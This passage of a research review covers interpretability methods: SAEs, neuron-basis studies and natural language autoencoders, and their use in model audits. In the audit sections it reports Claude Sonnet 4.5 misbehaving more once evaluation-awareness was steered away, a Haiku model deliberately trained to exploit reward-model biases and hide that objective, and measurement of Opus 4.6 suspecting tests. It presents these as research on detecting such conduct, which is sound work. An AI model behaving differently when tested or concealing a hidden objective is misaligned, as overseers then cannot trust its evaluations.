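### Two other routes to a unique answer

Nelson and colleagues seek uniqueness in their identifiable SAE by changing the geometry of the dictionary. Other groups change the account of what an activation contains. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the representation a language model learns to use for predicting the next token is approximately a weighted sum of terms of the form log p(concept | text). The proof requires that the possible next tokens are diverse enough, that the text almost determines which concepts are present, and that the probabilities of the concepts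 differ little from one next token to another.

If this is right, ordinary SAEs apply sparsity in the wrong place. A concept with a 0.99 probability of being present has a log probability of about −0.01, while one with a probability of 0.001 has a log probability of about −6.9, so a value near zero means that the concept is almost certainly present. Liu and colleagues convert the latents back into probabilities before imposing sparsity, and they report advantages over SAEs in tests that include 113 classification datasets. Their theorem describes what the latents ought to mean, but it does not guarantee that training will find them. They also acknowledge that when concepts outnumber dimensions, several sparse solutions may fit equally well, and some of these may be noise.

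Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, use the order of the tokens. An ordinary SAE treats each token separately, whereas their model lets concepts affect one another over time:

z_t = B z_{t−1} + M z_t + noise

Here z_t lists the concept values at token t, B holds the influence of the previous token's concepts, and M holds the influence of concepts on one another within the same token. If these influences are sparse and varied enough, the concepts are identifiable up to order and scale. Earlier methods from causal representation learning could handle only dozens or hundreds of concepts. Song, Sun and colleagues designed the linear version to handle the thousands needed for a language model.

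The method's assumptions don't fit well with how features are usually understood. It assumes an invertible linear map between activations and concepts, which again rules out superposition. It also assumes that concept values have a smooth probability density that is positive everywhere, but a concept that is absent from most tokens has a value of exactly zero on them, which violates this assumption.

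### Whether there are true concepts to recover

Theorems of this kind assume that a true list of concepts produced the data, and nobody has such a list for a language model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues drop the assumption that one list is the true one. They borrow the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordance" and illustrate it with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, they ask which distinctions in a model the available prompts and interventions can reveal, without assuming that these are the only real ones.

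This answer is reasonable, but it narrows the guarantee. Two teams that choose different pairs of texts could each recover a unique set of concepts, and the sets could differ. Each result would be sound for its own pairs, but neither would be the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues hoped for.

The assumptions are also hard to check. To confirm that sentiment sometimes changes while topic stays fixed, a researcher must be able to recognise both. Researchers can easily do this for concepts they already have in mind, but they cannot do it for the unexpected ones that unsupervised methods are meant to find. An assumption that holds in the training pairs may also fail in deployment, where new concepts vary and old ones combine in new ways.

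### Judging methods by what they achieve

Google DeepMind's interpretability team drew a different lesson from the same disappointments. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose that researchers choose a goal that matters for safety, called a North Star, and measure progress towards it with a proxy task that gives objective feedback. Success on a good proxy would make the researcher more confident of progress towards the goal. In a companion post, the team adds that interpretability can have a large impact without a near-complete understanding of models.

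The main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to show that the vector was the model's only variable for that awareness.

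Nanda and colleagues regret spending much of 2024 comparing SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, and improving that score without knowing what a lower but nonzero error meant. They say they learned far more from testing whether SAE probes generalise. The summary of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also gives disappointment with ambitious reverse-engineering as one reason the team changed its approach, though the team does not want all such work to stop.

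Both camps agree that reconstruction error and readable labels are not sufficient evidence, but they disagree about whether success on a well-chosen task is enough. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues object that a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. The audit, for example, shows that subtracting the vector changed behaviour on those tests. Whether 8% is close to the rate in real use depends on whether the vector removed awareness of testing and little else, since a vector with side effects could cause misbehaviour by itself. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a largely favourable reply to the DeepMind post, adds that the harder researchers optimise a proxy, the more likely it is to drift from the goal it stands for.

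Dense probes generalised almost perfectly in DeepMind's study but less well in Fomin's, so success in one transfer test did not reliably predict success in the next. But dense probes are not guaranteed to be unique, and they still transferred better than SAE probes in DeepMind's study and in Fomin's tests on Llama, so uniqueness is evidently not required for generalising.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues attribute the failures of SAE probes to training data that did not determine which features should carry over, and say that identifiability makes such failures predictable. So far they have explained failures only after the fact. A fairer test would be to look only at which concepts vary separately in the training data, predict which new datasets a probe will fail on, and then run the probe on them. They acknowledge that this test has yet to be done.

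## What sparse autoencoders are still useful for and what competes with them

How useful SAEs appear depends heavily on which tasks researchers pick. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) observe in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the best-known negative results come from tasks in which someone names a concept in advance, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or making a model write about the Golden Gate Bridge. Anyone who can name a concept can usually collect examples of it and train a linear probe, or ask the model to write about it. A probe on the activation also loses no information by ignoring the SAE, because the SAE's code contains nothing that the activation lacks.

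Peng and colleagues think SAEs have an advantage when researchers want to find which concepts matter, rather than study a concept chosen in advance. For example, they can't use a probe to find which concepts make a headline popular, because they don't know what to label. They may not know beforehand that surprising headlines get more clicks, even though surprise is a familiar concept. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs sometimes do well on concepts chosen in advance too.

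### Finding concepts nobody has named

Their main example is Movva and colleagues' 2025 method for generating hypotheses from text. It starts with a collection of texts and an outcome for each, such as headlines and the number of readers who clicked on them. The researchers train an SAE on embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text, and select the latents whose values best predict the outcome. A language model then describes those latents, and each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention protests get more clicks".

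This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. It also beat a version that skipped the SAE and selected numbers directly from the embeddings, which is the most informative comparison because the two versions differ only in whether they use the SAE.

The second example is about how a model computes its output. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 3.5 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and studied how it found a rhyme. They used transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that predict a later layer's output from an earlier layer. Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. Interventions on the model confirmed that it was planning ahead. When the model added 36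 and 59, one feature responded to sums ending in 5 and another to adding a number near 40 to a number near 50, which together give 95. A researcher listing concepts to test would probably not have included these.

Others have used SAEs to look for patterns in training data. Movva and colleagues found that people in one dataset of human preferences between model answers often preferred toxic answers and often rejected answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. Developers who train on such data would want to know this but might not think to check for it.

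### Whether a discovery survives a change of seed

Peng and colleagues argue that an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery than in detection, though they do not discuss training seeds. Once researchers have used a latent to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests attract clicks, a person or a language model can label the headlines for protests directly and test whether those labels predict clicks. This test doesn't use the latent, so it doesn't matter if the latent fired on only half of the protest headlines. A detector or a steering tool, however, relies on the latent every time it is used.

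Likewise, if a second training run has no latent for protests, the relationship between protests and clicks is just as real. But researchers have to check the relationship on new data. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 latents, none of them related to clicks, and a researcher keeps every latent whose apparent relationship would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. About 100 latents will pass, and about one of those would pass again on new headlines.

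The check also has to match the claim. Labelling headlines tests a claim about headlines, whether or not the language model uses the concept. Lindsey and colleagues needed interventions to show that Claude plans its rhymes, because labelling which poems mention rabbits could not have shown it.

Seeds matter more for what a search misses than for what it finds, because a researcher can test a dangerous concept once it is found but learns much less from finding none. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2, latents that were neither stable nor unstable reappeared in roughly 60% of runs on average. If runs are independent, a single run misses such a latent 40% of the time, but three runs all miss it only about 6% of the time (0.4³). If a latent returns in only 5% of runs, ten runs would still all miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Training a few more SAEs is therefore a good way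 to recover moderately repeatable features, but not the rarest ones.

### The return to neurons

Researchers could avoid the seed problem by studying the language model's own neurons, which need no learned dictionary. A neuron in a feed-forward block multiplies its fixed output vector by its current value and adds the result to the running total passed from layer to layer.

Neurons are also less arbitrary than the axes of an SAE. Two rotated dictionaries can rebuild the same activations equally well, but rotating the inputs to neurons can change the network's output, even if we undo the rotation afterwards. For example, if two neurons receive the inputs (2, −1), ReLU gives (2, 0). If we first rotate the inputs anticlockwise by 45°, they become (2.12, 0.71). ReLU leaves both values unchanged because they are positive, so rotating back gives (2, −1) instead of (2, 0). Newer models use smoother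 functions than ReLU, but these also act on each neuron separately.

Researchers had set neurons aside because so many appeared polysemantic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped establish that view, argued that this was mostly a mistake. His preliminary estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B is that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's output, so positive and negative values count separately. A neuron with one clear job when positive and an unrelated one when negative has two clean poles, so the estimate doesn't mean that 90% of neurons stand for a single concept. It is still a reasonable comparison with SAE latents, because most of them cannot go negative.

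Cammarata attributes much of the apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to respond to related things as well during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to words with "pr", random-looking web addresses and Bengali, but the addresses and the Bengali turned out to be "pr" words when decoded and translated.

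These examples are persuasive, but the method leaves a lot to the reader's judgment. A reader willing to follow a chain from "iy" to "do it yourself" could connect many things that have little in common. The estimate also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and Cammarata says that the choice of threshold changes the share of neurons with one job. Bricken and colleagues' 2023 ratings, in which neurons did so badly, covered weak activations as well as strong ones.

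In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. He now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The model has not changed, and sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the increase must come from better tools, a different standard, or both. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls the essay an important update but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. He called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

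One way to limit the freedom of interpretation is to test descriptions by using them to make predictions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents describe neurons in a newer Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. A judge that saw only the description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this an easy test, and SAE latents from networks with random weights also scored well on tests of this kind. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with values predicted token by token from the description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage.

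They also found that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, and the 92.2% covers only neurons in the selected groups. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. To stay within it, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear description, 286,000 descriptions would be too many for a person to read to understand how the model processes one token.

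Explaining one behaviour may require far fewer neurons than preserving every prediction. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that neurons in feed-forward blocks are as sparse a basis as SAE features. They use these neurons to trace circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour.

### What a neuron adds and what makes it fire

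*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, suggests why a neuron can look polysemantic and still have a clear function. It examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel of John. In both cases it promotes the word "John". Its automatic description, which covers only what makes it fire, does not mention John.

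In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the output at once about 1% of the time or less. This is compatible with the 2023 finding that a single neuron can fire on both academic citations and Korean text, because that finding is about the inputs that activate a neuron. The older evidence was therefore a weaker guide to a neuron's function than many researchers assumed.

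The John neuron would be a poor detector of religious text, however clean its output is. A companion post, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks in open models, choosing them without labelled examples. The neurons generally found harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. SAEs show the same pattern in detection, so avoiding a learned dictionary is not enough to beat a labelled method on a known concept. A neuron can also miss examples of its concept, just as a latent can, so using a fixed set of neurons does not guarantee good detection on unfamiliar data.

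Incomplete explanations are also still a problem. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that a neuron for pointed objects could have a harmful role when it fires with one for socks. Correct descriptions of both neurons would not reveal that role.

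### Explanations in ordinary language

SAEs and neurons both leave the researcher with a long list of items to interpret. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced a method that produces readable text directly. The technical paper by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describes two language models that work as a pair, both made from copies of the model under study:

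1. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when ‖h − ĥ‖² is small, while the reconstructor learns to make the same error smaller.

Like an SAE, the pair encodes and reconstructs activations, but it uses a few paragraphs of text instead of a sparse code. After training, the reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

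Step 3 does not require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries of ordinary text, and added a penalty to keep the verbaliser from drifting far from that starting point. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions turned into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. The finished system doesn't seem to rely on a hidden code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

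But the descriptions contain many invented details. According to one description, a text on Korean historical records named a particular royal chronicle, but the text did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's theme were more often right than those about names or quotations, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more trustworthy. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, probably because the verbaliser faced little penalty for false details. Deleting a false claim harmed the reconstruction less than deleting a true one, although the difference was noisy. This is a new kind of identifiability problem, because many descriptions, some partly false, lead to nearly the same activation.

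A description saying that the model suspects a test can't be checked against the input the way a claim about the input can. The researchers therefore changed conditions that should affect such a suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as "aware" if any of their descriptions mentioned being evaluated. On transcripts of ordinary coding sessions, 2 of 50 responses (4%) counted as aware. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Results near 5% are weak evidence because they barely exceed the rate for coding sessions. Steering provided stronger evidence, since steering towards or away from awareness moved the measure in the expected direction on all six evaluations in the main steering test. The researchers use the measure to compare conditions, not as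 the probability that the model suspects a test.

### SAEs and their competitors in model audits

An audit for hidden behaviour is a good test of Peng and colleagues' distinction because the auditor does not know what to look for. Anthropic researchers built a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a secret objective for such audits. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. For example, it adds chocolate to recipes and avoids recommending that users see a doctor.

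In earlier Anthropic work, AI agents could uncover the objective with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the study, but failed with an SAE whose training text lacked those documents. The first SAE may have helped mostly by letting the agents search for training text that revealed the objective.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with an SAE and a natural language autoencoder, both trained only on generic text. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. The researchers varied its tools and its access to the training data:

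| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the natural language autoencoder | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the cause | No reliable gain |
| Early training text only | No gain, because search already worked well | No reliable gain |
| All training data | Higher success rate | No reliable gain |

The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. So an SAE can fail at discovery as well as detection if its dictionary lacks the relevant concept. Peng and colleagues' distinction explains where SAEs could be useful, but they can still fail there.

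The comparison favoured the natural language autoencoder in two ways. First, its verbaliser started as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictional study, while the SAE had to learn everything from generic text. The descriptions could therefore have come partly from that knowledge. Running the same verbaliser on activations from an ordinary Haiku model would help show how much. An auditor might not mind, since the knowledge came from the suspect model and led to the right answer. Second, the researchers trained both tools at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder trained at a later layer included specific biases but not reward models, and an auditor of a new model would not know which layer to choose. The natural language autoencoder also did not significantly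 increase the number of individual biases that agents found.

In audits of real models, nobody knows the answer in advance, so each finding needs a separate check. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. Natural language descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it answered, so the researchers looked for faulty training examples and found some with the prompt translated into English and the answer left untranslated.

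In another case from the same audit, the researchers used SAE features to check the descriptions. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which could look like deception. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. To test this, the researchers built an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The graph estimates influence without intervening on the features directly, but it supported the more innocent explanation using a different method.

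Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest working this way in general, using quick descriptions to generate hypotheses and slower methods to test them. This nearly reverses the role that Peng and colleagues proposed for SAEs, since here the SAE tested an idea that came from elsewhere. Anthropic has also kept working on SAEs alongside the newer method. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026), published a month after it announced that method, included new work on SAEs that average over a whole turn of a conversation.
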